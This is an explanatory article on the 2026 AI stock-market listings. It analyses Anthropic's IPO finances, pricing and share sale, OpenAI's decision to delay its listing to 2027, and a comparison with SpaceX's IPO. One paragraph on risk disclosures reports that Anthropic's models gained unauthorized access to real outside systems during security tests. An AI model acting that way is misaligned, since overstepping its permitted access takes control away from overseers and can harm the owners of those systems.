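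Some of the bad news had little to do with demand. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, abruptly left his post on November 12. On December 4 Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report to the SEC. Nvidia is so large that its own problems can pull down the Nasdaq, which makes the index a less reliable measure of how investors viewed AI.

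### The midterm elections

On November 3 the Democratic Party won control of Congress and several governorships. Many Democrats had campaigned against new data centers, which are unpopular with neighbors because they use a lot of electricity and water. The new governors of Texas and Georgia, two large states that had offered data centers financial incentives, had promised to stop new construction.

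Data center stocks fell on November 4, and the next day the selling spread to the rest of the industry. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025. AMD fell 17% and Nvidia 9%. The data center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each lost more than 14%. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity planned for 2028.

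Investors had valued companies with existing data centers largely for the ones they were going to build, so these companies fell sharply even though a ban on new data centers would make theirs scarcer and might let them charge more. A company can't build a data center without a permit, and lenders may hesitate to finance it in the first place.

The election probably explains much of that two-day fall, because the stocks most exposed to construction limits fell hardest, but it can't explain why companies had already pulled their IPOs in September and October. Investors quoted in The Straits Times were not surprised by the size of the losses, given how much chip and infrastructure stocks had risen before. The political risk was also still uncertain, because the winners would not take office until January and a national ban would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

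### Was it only a question of price?

Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, blamed the pulled IPOs on owners who would not accept a lower valuation. He told Chittum that this did not mean the companies had bad business models: "It's a question of price." On this view, a company that can't sell its shares at $40 might find plenty of buyers at $30.

Ritter is almost certainly right in one sense, because nearly any share will sell at a low enough price. But that doesn't explain why investors were offering less. In the earlier example, the company's value fell from $25 billion to $20 billion when the required return rose from 9% to 10%. It would fall by the same amount if investors still required 9% but expected growth of 4% instead of 5%. A share price can fall because interest rates have risen or because investors have lost some faith in the business, and the price alone doesn't show which.

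Bond prices help to separate doubts about the business from concern that shares were too expensive. Lenders get the same interest however fast a company grows and lose money mainly if it fails to pay, so they have little reason to care whether its shares are too expensive. When they demanded 16% from CoreWeave, they were worried that it might not be able to repay them, which is a doubt about the business, or at least about how it pays for its growth.

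Oura, which was able to wait, fits Ritter's diagnosis well. Elice fits it in part. Investors were willing to own the stock after it fell on its first day, so the offer price had been too high for the market by then. But they also had doubts about Elice's future customers.

For a company like Nscale, price and business model are hard to separate. Oura could have accepted a lower price and gone on selling the same rings, although its existing shareholders would have received less money. But if Nscale sells its shares for half the price it hoped for, it has half as much money for construction and has to sell more shares, borrow more or build less. Borrowing more makes lenders nervous and raises its interest costs, and building less puts at risk the contracts that attracted investors.

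## Why did Anthropic go ahead, and at what price?

Unlike Nscale, Anthropic did not urgently need the money from an IPO. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That was more than it raised in November, so it could have waited for a better market.

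### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said little about why it wanted to go public. On June 4, three days after the confidential filing, president and co-founder Daniela Amodei said the cost of training AI models was driving companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Anthropic did not say why it chose November, even in its October announcement of the public filing.

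The prospectus supports Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and data centers, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had enough money to cover the next year's commitments twice, but only about a sixth of the $895.4 billion. It expected revenue from customers to cover much of the rest. If customers spent less than it hoped, it would have to raise the money another way, and a listed company can sell new shares much more easily than a private one.

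Anthropic had a good reason to go public at some point. Outsiders made most of the arguments for doing it in November, and there were serious arguments for waiting.

### Revenue, costs and an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's first prospectus covered the first half of 2026. A week later, on November 2, it added the third quarter.

| Billions of dollars | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
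| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | about 1.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 1.6 | about 2.5 | about 4.2 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |
| Part of the net loss due to revalued financing | 72.4 | about 22 | 94 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others. Some reports give first-half revenue as $16.2 billion, probably because they subtracted a rounded $17.0 billion for the third quarter from $33.2 billion for the first nine months. The unrounded third-quarter figure is $16.956 billion, which puts the first half at about $16.27 billion.

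Most of Anthropic's net loss, which was five times as large as its revenue, came from convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, a company reports a larger loss on these notes the more its shares rise. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may exchange the loan for ten shares, which are worth $10 each at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the loan is worth $300. The company then owes $200 more than before and has to report a $200 loss, although it hasn't paid anyone anything.

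Anthropic's value and this charge both rose enormously in 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports another $8.72 billion of noncash charges on other financial instruments in the first-half accounts. Without these charges, the $80.7 billion loss becomes a profit of about $0.4 billion. Anthropic's operations lost $693 million, so that profit presumably came partly from interest on its large cash reserves.

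The charge recurred in the third quarter and will stop when the notes become shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a long review of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the notes as effectively converted already and called the company profitable.

How profitable Anthropic was depends on the measure. Its adjusted profit leaves out noncash donations and the shares it gives its employees. Employees would want more cash if they didn't get shares, so this pay is a real cost to the other shareholders. In the first half, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, but the company said this was partly because of when customers paid and when its own bills came due. On the standard measure, operating profit, Anthropic was close to breaking even, as few companies with revenue growing this fast are.

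Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts this spending at $5 billion. But the third quarter also included $2 billion of noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

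The expensive computing power still matters more for the future. It reduced the adjusted profit margin from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic can only lower the cost by making more of the long-term capacity commitments that worried investors.

### The case for waiting

The selloff was the most obvious reason to wait, because anyone who bought Anthropic's shares would be investing in an industry that was losing value every week.

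Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so it was disappointing only compared with the earlier rate, but a valuation of $2 trillion left little room for disappointment. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

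Some of Anthropic's advisers had counted on these results to reassure investors. The figures confirmed that customers were still spending more, but also that competition had begun to push prices down. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion over the same period.

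Investors worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* reports that investors asked Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, whether these models would squeeze the company's profit margins. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, said that most people don't need the most advanced models. Accel had invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, so Clements had no reason to play down the company's prospects. Data on business spending supported his point by showing that Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, had already overtaken the company's more advanced Fable.

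Anthropic's executives answered that they could keep charging a premium as long as their models kept improving. The third-quarter figures fit this so far, since $600 million is less than 4% of the quarter's revenue. But they are little evidence of whether it will hold in 2028 or 2029, when many of the big bills are due.

The length of those commitments is probably the most serious objection. Customers who pay for what they use supplied 80% of first-half revenue, and many of them have made no long-term commitment to Anthropic. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity for years, even if it doesn't use it. One equipment lease requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and missing a payment on some contracts could put Anthropic in default on others. Nscale's investors worried about whether customers would still want its data centers in a few years. Anthropic is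 one of those customers, so its shareholders take on the related risk that it will owe money for capacity it no longer needs.

Anthropic also depends on a fairly small group of large companies. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly half of the revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products.

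On safety, Anthropic told investors that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It warned that an AI incident could be too severe for the insurance industry to cover. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded information from Anthropic in October, and the company was in a legal dispute with the Department of War.

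Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so their presence alone proves little. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business, so its prospectus played down both the danger from advanced AI and the company's willingness to give up profit for safety. An investor might fear that Anthropic would hold back a profitable model, while critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) feared that shareholders would push it to put commercial success first.

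### The case for November

Fund managers who wanted to own a company that mainly develops AI models had very little choice on the US stock market. Google develops some of the best models, but its shareholders also own a huge advertising business. OpenAI had postponed its listing. Many funds can't buy shares in private companies, or can buy only a few, so for them Anthropic's IPO was the first real chance to own one of the leading American AI developers directly. If Anthropic waited until 2027, it might have to compete with OpenAI for these investors.

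With the other listings out of the way, fund managers also had more time and money for Anthropic's.

Anthropic could also show investors the kind of customers that infrastructure companies were still hoping for. According to Franzen, more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million on its products in the 12 months to September, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. Anthropic said on its IPO website that more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000, over 12 times as many as a year earlier.

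The calendar made a short delay difficult. Few companies go public between Thanksgiving and January, because investors are closing their books for the year and then go on vacation. If Anthropic had missed the week of November 16, it would have had perhaps two or three workable weeks left in the year. It could have gone public in January, but the age of its accounts limited how much longer it could wait. The SEC generally doesn't let a company go public on accounts more than about 135 days old, and from mid-February it requires audited figures for the full year. Under the same rule, the June accounts became too old on November 12. After that, Anthropic would have had to show its third-quarter results to go public, so waiting would not have spared it the questions about slower growth.

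January was not certain to be a better time to list, since a rate rise was likely in December and the new governors were about to take office. Peter Singlehurst, head of the private companies team at the investment firm Baillie Gifford, doubted that anyone ever looks back and wishes a company had listed a week earlier, when the market was up. The Business Times printed his remark on November 18, after the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies had fallen 2.7% in a week.

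Singlehurst has a point about a one-week delay, but the argument is weaker for longer ones. A company that sells shares after a selloff as deep as the one since early October gets noticeably less for them. Anthropic could bear the lower price because it was selling only a small part of the company.

### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

By the day of the public filing, investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August, though Nolan noted that some still thought the company could reach $2.4 trillion once its shares were trading. By early November, prospective buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

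None of these figures was a price Anthropic had publicly asked for. On November 10 it announced its first price range, $70 to $78 a share. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion. Eight days later Anthropic set the offer price at $83, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 trillion.

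Anthropic's valuation depends heavily on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny, a small blog, calculated it from the filing. About 13.09 billion shares would exist after the IPO, worth $916 billion at $70 a share and $1.02 trillion at $78. Employees and others also held options and stock awards that could become another 2.85 billion shares. Including those raised the valuation to between $1.12 trillion and $1.24 trillion.

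The newspapers' figures are higher still. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, as does The Business Times's figure of $1.4 trillion at $78. The newspapers were probably counting further shares that Anthropic might have to issue later. At the final price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.5 trillion on the widest count. Headlines about the valuation mostly used the widest count, so the fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is probably a fair comparison.

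No investor had ever paid a price that valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, so the $500 billion drop in three months was less humiliating than it sounds. When investors last bought shares, in May, they valued the company at $965 billion. The price in November was some 40% to 50% higher than that, even after subtracting the new money raised in the IPO. The investors who bought in May were still well ahead, so they had less reason to resist a lower price than Oura's owners did.

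The price was also close to May's relative to sales. In May investors valued Anthropic at about 20 times its run-rate revenue of $47 billion. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, and $1.5 trillion is about 22 times that. The valuations discussed in August had grown faster than the business.

Being valued at $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion mattered less to Anthropic itself than the gap suggests. The company sold about $107 billion of shares in November, or 7% of its value at $1.5 trillion. At $2 trillion, it could have raised the same amount by selling a little over 5%. Existing owners therefore gave up less than two percentage points more of the company at the lower valuation, a modest loss compared with the risk that the market would fall further or that investors would stop buying new shares altogether.

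### The sale

At the start of the deal, on November 9, a representative of Anthropic emailed the banks a version of the registration papers that listed about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80 each, then wrote again to say the pricing figures were wrong. Those terms would have raised up to $69.3 billion, an amount that appeared in at least one headline. The Information reported that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents.

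The official terms came out the next day, when the roadshow started. Anthropic and its co-founders offered 825 million shares, which would bring in $64.35 billion at $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026).

Anthropic was selling 801,351,354 of these shares, and its seven co-founders were selling the other 23,648,646, less than 3% of the total. At $83 each, the founders' shares were worth just under $2 billion, an average of about $280 million per founder. Buyers could see that nearly all their money would go into the business, and that the founders were keeping most of their shares.

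Orders came in quickly. By November 17 the banks were telling investors to expect a price at or above the top of the range, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that investors had ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic was able to raise both its price and the size of its sale, which is much better evidence of demand than the order figure. As Oura had found out, a figure like this proves little by itself.

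At the final price of $83, the sale comes out as follows:

980 million shares × $83 = $81.3 billion

That was about 26% more than the most Anthropic could have raised on the original terms. Most of the increase came from selling 19% more shares, and the rest from an offer price 6% above the top of the range. The over-allotment option let the banks sell another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion, which accounts for the higher total of $93.5 billion that Reuters and others reported. Either total was a record, ahead of SpaceX's IPO in June.

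Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If they took all of it, they bought about 196 million shares for $16.3 billion, nearly eight times the size of Oura's entire planned IPO. In most IPOs, large funds get nearly all the shares, and small investors have to buy on the exchange the next day, often at a higher price. Here many of them could pay the offer price, though they took the same risk as the funds that the shares would fall below it. Their orders helped Anthropic, which had to find buyers for an enormous number of shares while many funds were losing money on other AI stocks.

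### The $26 billion from suppliers

Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the IPO price. Together the two sales brought in $107.3 billion, or $119.5 billion with the over-allotment option.

The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia was buying about $10 billion. The buyers received Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but no votes. They generally become ordinary voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer.

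This money helped Anthropic a lot in a nervous market. The seven companies had agreed before the roadshow began to buy shares at whatever price the IPO set, so Anthropic didn't have to find buyers among the funds for about a quarter of November's total. The sale was still conditional on the IPO going through.

It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's shares are worth. All seven companies make chips or rent out computing power, and Anthropic and its suppliers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on both. Some of the $26 billion will eventually return to the companies that invested it, as payment for their products. Nvidia might reasonably buy shares at a price that a pension fund would refuse, because it also profits when Anthropic builds another data center. Still, the suppliers paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, and the public part of the sale was three times as large as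 theirs.

Anthropic already had close ties to its suppliers. Dina reports that Amazon and Google would together own more than a quarter of the company after the IPO. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it, and they now had another reason to want its shares to do well.

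## Why did OpenAI put off its listing until 2027?

OpenAI gave up on a 2026 IPO before AI stocks began to fall in October, so the selloff can't have been the reason. On June 8, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it too had filed confidentially. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) counted it as the third large AI company racing to list. Within three weeks, OpenAI was considering a delay.

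### From late 2026 to the first half of 2027

On June 25 the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward a listing in 2027. It had been aiming for the second half of 2026 and had hired bankers and lawyers, according to a summary in The Decoder. Its advisers recommended waiting because technology stocks were volatile and SpaceX's shares had done badly since its IPO that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a $1 trillion valuation, which The Decoder took to be the main reason for the delay.

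OpenAI gave up much less by delaying its listing than Oura did three months later. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI had not set a date or held any pre-IPO meetings with investors. SoftBank's shareholders suffered the immediate losses. The Japanese investment group expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shares fell by as much as 13% in a day.

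In October 2025 Reuters reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was already considering a 2027 listing, with a filing in late 2026, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI evidently sped up its plans in the first half of 2026 and then returned to roughly Friar's original schedule.

In August Friar told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She described an IPO as "another fundraise" and said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. She also told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, relays these remarks from CNBC, which heard about them from two people.

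On September 11, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada (2026) calls Altman's answer the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year.

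By December 1 OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Friar had given roughly the same date in August, so the fall selloff had not yet delayed the IPO much further, but it had made raising money in the meantime harder for OpenAI.

### The private round

OpenAI looked for private investors instead. Its targets changed quickly:

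| 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion | $852 billion | Investors committed the money |
| Mid-September | – | Investors offered $1.2 trillion; OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion | Early talks |
| September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's first target |
| December 1 | At most $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion received by November 6 |

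The mid-September figures come from Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). Most of the rest come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which summarizes reports by the Financial Times, Bloomberg and The Information.

In most years, eleven billion dollars would have made this one of the largest private funding rounds in the world. But OpenAI was used to investors offering more than it asked for, and now it had to cut both targets and give investors extra time. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

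Investors complained that they couldn't see enough of OpenAI's finances and that it was spending its cash too fast. In September, OpenAI told them to expect annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Companies have some freedom in how they calculate annualized (or run-rate) revenue, but a correction that large still makes investors question the company's other figures.

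OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying employees in shares. Anthropic's was $567 million. Anthropic published its figure in a prospectus, while journalists reported OpenAI's, so the comparison is less certain. Still, only an enormous error would change the conclusion that OpenAI lost far more.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that the portion from businesses had doubled. It forecast that revenue would triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's report that revenue was flat in October and November made that forecast harder to believe.

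OpenAI was not about to run out of money. The Information reported that the company might use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover both years if they paid all of it, though they may not have paid it all at once.

Meanwhile, Anthropic sold more than $100 billion of shares, showing that many investors wanted to own part of an AI company. Yet OpenAI couldn't raise the last $9 billion of a round less than a fifth the size of Anthropic's sale.

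Price is part of the explanation. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was asking for 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion, while Anthropic sold its shares at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Annualizing a growing company's latest month usually gives a higher figure than annualizing its latest quarter, so Anthropic was probably cheaper still on a matching basis. Anthropic's investors could also read a prospectus and sell their shares the next morning. OpenAI's shares would be much harder to sell, and its operating loss was nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

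Anthropic's IPO can't have started OpenAI's fundraising trouble. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a shortfall on November 2, more than two weeks before Anthropic's shares traded. The IPO probably made the trouble worse. One investor who owned shares in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from it.

### Safety, price and finances

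Altman's explanation fits the dates poorly. Coxon resigned more than ten weeks after the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027, and about three weeks after news of Friar's remarks to employees. Concern about safety may have ruled out listing "sooner", which Friar had left open, but it didn't create the plan to wait.

It is also unclear how postponing an IPO makes AI safer. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion privately that same month, and money from private investors pays for the same models. Altman could reasonably answer that a newly listed company has to please shareholders just when it may need to slow down, or that the public was too alarmed for a calm sale. He told Fortune the timing depended partly on "what the moment is like in society with this technology". He was still asking for caution on November 18, the day before Anthropic's debut, when he said he didn't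 know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and called the race between AI companies a bad thing (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the fears seriously but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about their present problems. That suspicion seems fair, since an executive loses much less by saying that the world isn't ready for an IPO than by saying that the company's accounts aren't.

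Price fits the June report much better as an explanation for the delay. Altman's demand for a $1 trillion valuation was less extravagant than some coverage suggested. The Decoder compared it with a private valuation of $730 billion, which leaves out the $122 billion investors committed in March. Including that money, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Altman wanted about 17% more. The $1 trillion was also close to the $965 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic.

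But if reaching a $1 trillion valuation had been the only obstacle, it should have been gone by September, when private investors were offering $1.2 trillion. OpenAI had filed its draft in June and might still have listed late in the year. Instead it asked private investors for more, and Altman ruled out 2026. He may have raised his price as valuations rose. Still, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), he told Vanity Fair in October that OpenAI's mission would come before its share price, and that if the shares dropped, "then it falls". Altman owns no OpenAI shares, so unlike Oura's owners, he would not have been selling his own stake too cheaply.

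OpenAI had a financial reason to wait at each of these dates. Fortune reported that it had a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025. Noncash charges can make up much of a net loss, as Anthropic's accounts show, but OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 leaves little doubt that it was spending far more than it earned. By August Anthropic had overtaken it in quarterly revenue and reported an operating profit, and investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's accounts before it listed.

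The September revenue correction shows the risk of listing sooner. OpenAI could correct the figure privately, and the press didn't report it until October 8. If OpenAI had been marketing an IPO, it would have had to disclose the correction in an amended prospectus, perhaps days before setting a price. If it had found the error after selling shares, the buyers could have sued.

No OpenAI executive has said publicly that the accounts weren't ready. Companies with large losses do go public, but investors pay less for them, so finances and price are hard to separate as explanations for the delay. Most likely, Altman wanted a price that OpenAI couldn't yet justify to public investors with its figures, and he and Friar hoped that another few quarters of growth would change that.

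### Letting Anthropic go first

In June, after Anthropic had filed but before OpenAI announced its own filing, one analyst argued that OpenAI had the advantage. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which collects data on private investments, told Reuters that Anthropic had "volunteered to absorb all the disclosure risk first" and that OpenAI now had "a free option" to see how large investors reacted to an AI developer's audited accounts before it chose a price (quoted in TechFinitive's *Anthropic’s IPO is a milestone for AI*).

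No company like Anthropic or OpenAI had ever listed on the US stock market, so the first to try had to guess what investors would pay and which numbers would alarm them. By waiting, OpenAI could see how investors reacted to Anthropic's accounts before deciding whether to list. It could follow quickly and ask for a high price if they reacted well, or stay private and avoid a public failure if they didn't.

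OpenAI learned a lot from Anthropic's listing. The prospectus showed OpenAI its main rival's customers, costs and contracts, including $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlighted that figure on the day the prospectus appeared. OpenAI also saw investors press Anthropic about open-weight models and falling prices, and it can prepare its own answers.

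Most useful of all was the price. If investors paid 22 times annualized revenue for OpenAI too, it would be worth about $1.1 trillion:

$50 billion × 22 = $1.1 trillion

This is more than Altman wanted in June and less than OpenAI was asking for in December. It is also probably generous, because Anthropic was close to breaking even and OpenAI was not, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week. By waiting, OpenAI avoided the risk of a similar fall, which would have been embarrassing and might have hurt its employees and early backers.

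But others could learn from Anthropic's IPO too, including the investors to whom OpenAI was trying to sell shares privately that fall. They could now compare OpenAI's price with one set on a stock exchange. Rolfes's argument works best for a company that can wait without raising money, so it fits OpenAI less well.

Waiting had disadvantages too. Some of the money that funds put into Anthropic might have gone to OpenAI. More importantly, OpenAI missed a good market. If it had kept to the early end of its original schedule, it would have listed by September 30, when US stocks were close to their record. SpaceX's shares were a reason for caution, and a rushed prospectus might have gone badly, but private investors were willing to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion that month. By December it was struggling to fill a smaller round at an only slightly higher valuation.

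There is little evidence that OpenAI delayed its listing to watch Anthropic. Friar said OpenAI was "running our own race", and the people who spoke to the New York Times gave other reasons. But OpenAI's advisers were already learning from another company's IPO when they pointed to SpaceX's shares in June.

OpenAI can still list in 2027 if its accounts improve and investors regain interest. The Financial Times thought it too soon to say that the company had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). By then Anthropic will have published several more quarters of results, which could help OpenAI if they are good, but if they are bad, OpenAI will have to explain why its business is different.

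## How does Anthropic's IPO compare with SpaceX's?

SpaceX's IPO is the only one close to Anthropic's in size. Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company went public on June 12 in what was then the largest IPO in history, nearly three times the size of the previous record. OpenAI's advisers could cite it when they argued later that month for waiting.

### SpaceX's IPO in June

Most companies publish a price range and let investors' orders decide where in the range, or outside it, the price ends up. SpaceX did without a range, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It asked for $135 a share and confirmed that price on June 11, while US markets were still open:

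555,555,555 shares × $135 = $75 billion

The odd number of shares is what comes out of dividing $75 billion by $135, so SpaceX had evidently decided how much money it wanted and worked backwards. The Daily Record (2026) put the company's value at $1.77 trillion, based on the shares that existed:

13.08 billion shares × $135 = $1.77 trillion

Reuters had reported before the sale that SpaceX was seeking $1.75 trillion, so investors paid more or less what the company had asked.

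SpaceX's IPO was the first in the US with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), a summary of the deal by the law firm Davis Polk. The company planned to spend the money mainly on its Starship rocket and a new generation of Starlink internet satellites. It also wanted to build AI data centers in orbit and a chip factory in Texas, as 杨 reports in *SpaceX收涨20%！IPO募资总额升至857亿美元，“绿鞋”超额配售落定*.

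SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day and closed at $160.95, according to Michigan Public (2026). That price valued the company at $2.1 trillion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire. The shares rose almost 20% more on the next trading day.

### SpaceX's shares since June

| 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the $135 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, close | $160.95 | +19% |
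| June 15, close | $192.50 | +43% |
| June 23, soon after the open | $147.11 | +9% |
| July 15, during trading | $134 | −1% |
| Late October | $145.23 | +8% |
| November 27, early morning | $127.44 | −6% |
| December 4, close | about $132 | −2% |

The June 23 price comes from Combs's *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (2026). The autumn prices come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), and the December close is calculated from EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

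SpaceX first traded below its offer price on July 15, a little over a month after its debut. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) gives several reasons. SpaceX had borrowed $25 billion on the bond market in June, soon after raising a large sum from shareholders. Investors were uneasy about companies that borrowed to build AI infrastructure, and they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Daniela Hathorn, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, thought that some early buyers were taking profits and that others had been too optimistic.

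By then the stock had joined the Nasdaq 100 index, so funds that track the index had to buy it. The stock still fell 13% after joining.

Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, said a fall of a couple of dollars below the offer price was not a tragedy in itself, but SpaceX mattered to investors' mood. He was probably right about both. SpaceX's shares were back above $135 by late October, when the selloff in AI stocks was well under way, and fell below it again in November.

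### Which IPO was larger?

Anthropic's IPO raised more money than SpaceX's, whether the extra shares from the banks' over-allotment option are counted for both companies or for neither. Some people have been confused because they compared a total that includes those shares with one that doesn't.

| Billions of dollars | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Without the over-allotment option | 75.0 | 81.3 |
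| With the option | 86.25 | 93.5 |
| Part of the full total that went to the company, before fees | 86.25 | 91.6 |

SpaceX's banks used their whole option, as the company announced in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That release is also the source of the often-quoted total of $85.7 billion. It calls this figure gross proceeds, meaning the money raised before fees, but the arithmetic gives a little more:

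638,888,888 shares × $135 = $86.25 billion

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026) explains the $85.7 billion figure using a later SpaceX filing. It is the amount SpaceX had left after paying $575 million in commissions and other costs.

The EconoTimes headline appeared on November 19, the morning after Anthropic set its price. It was accurate, but it compared SpaceX's total with the option to Anthropic's without it. Nobody outside the deal yet knew whether Anthropic's banks would buy the extra shares. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that they had bought all 147 million of them:

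1.127 billion shares × $83 = $93.5 billion

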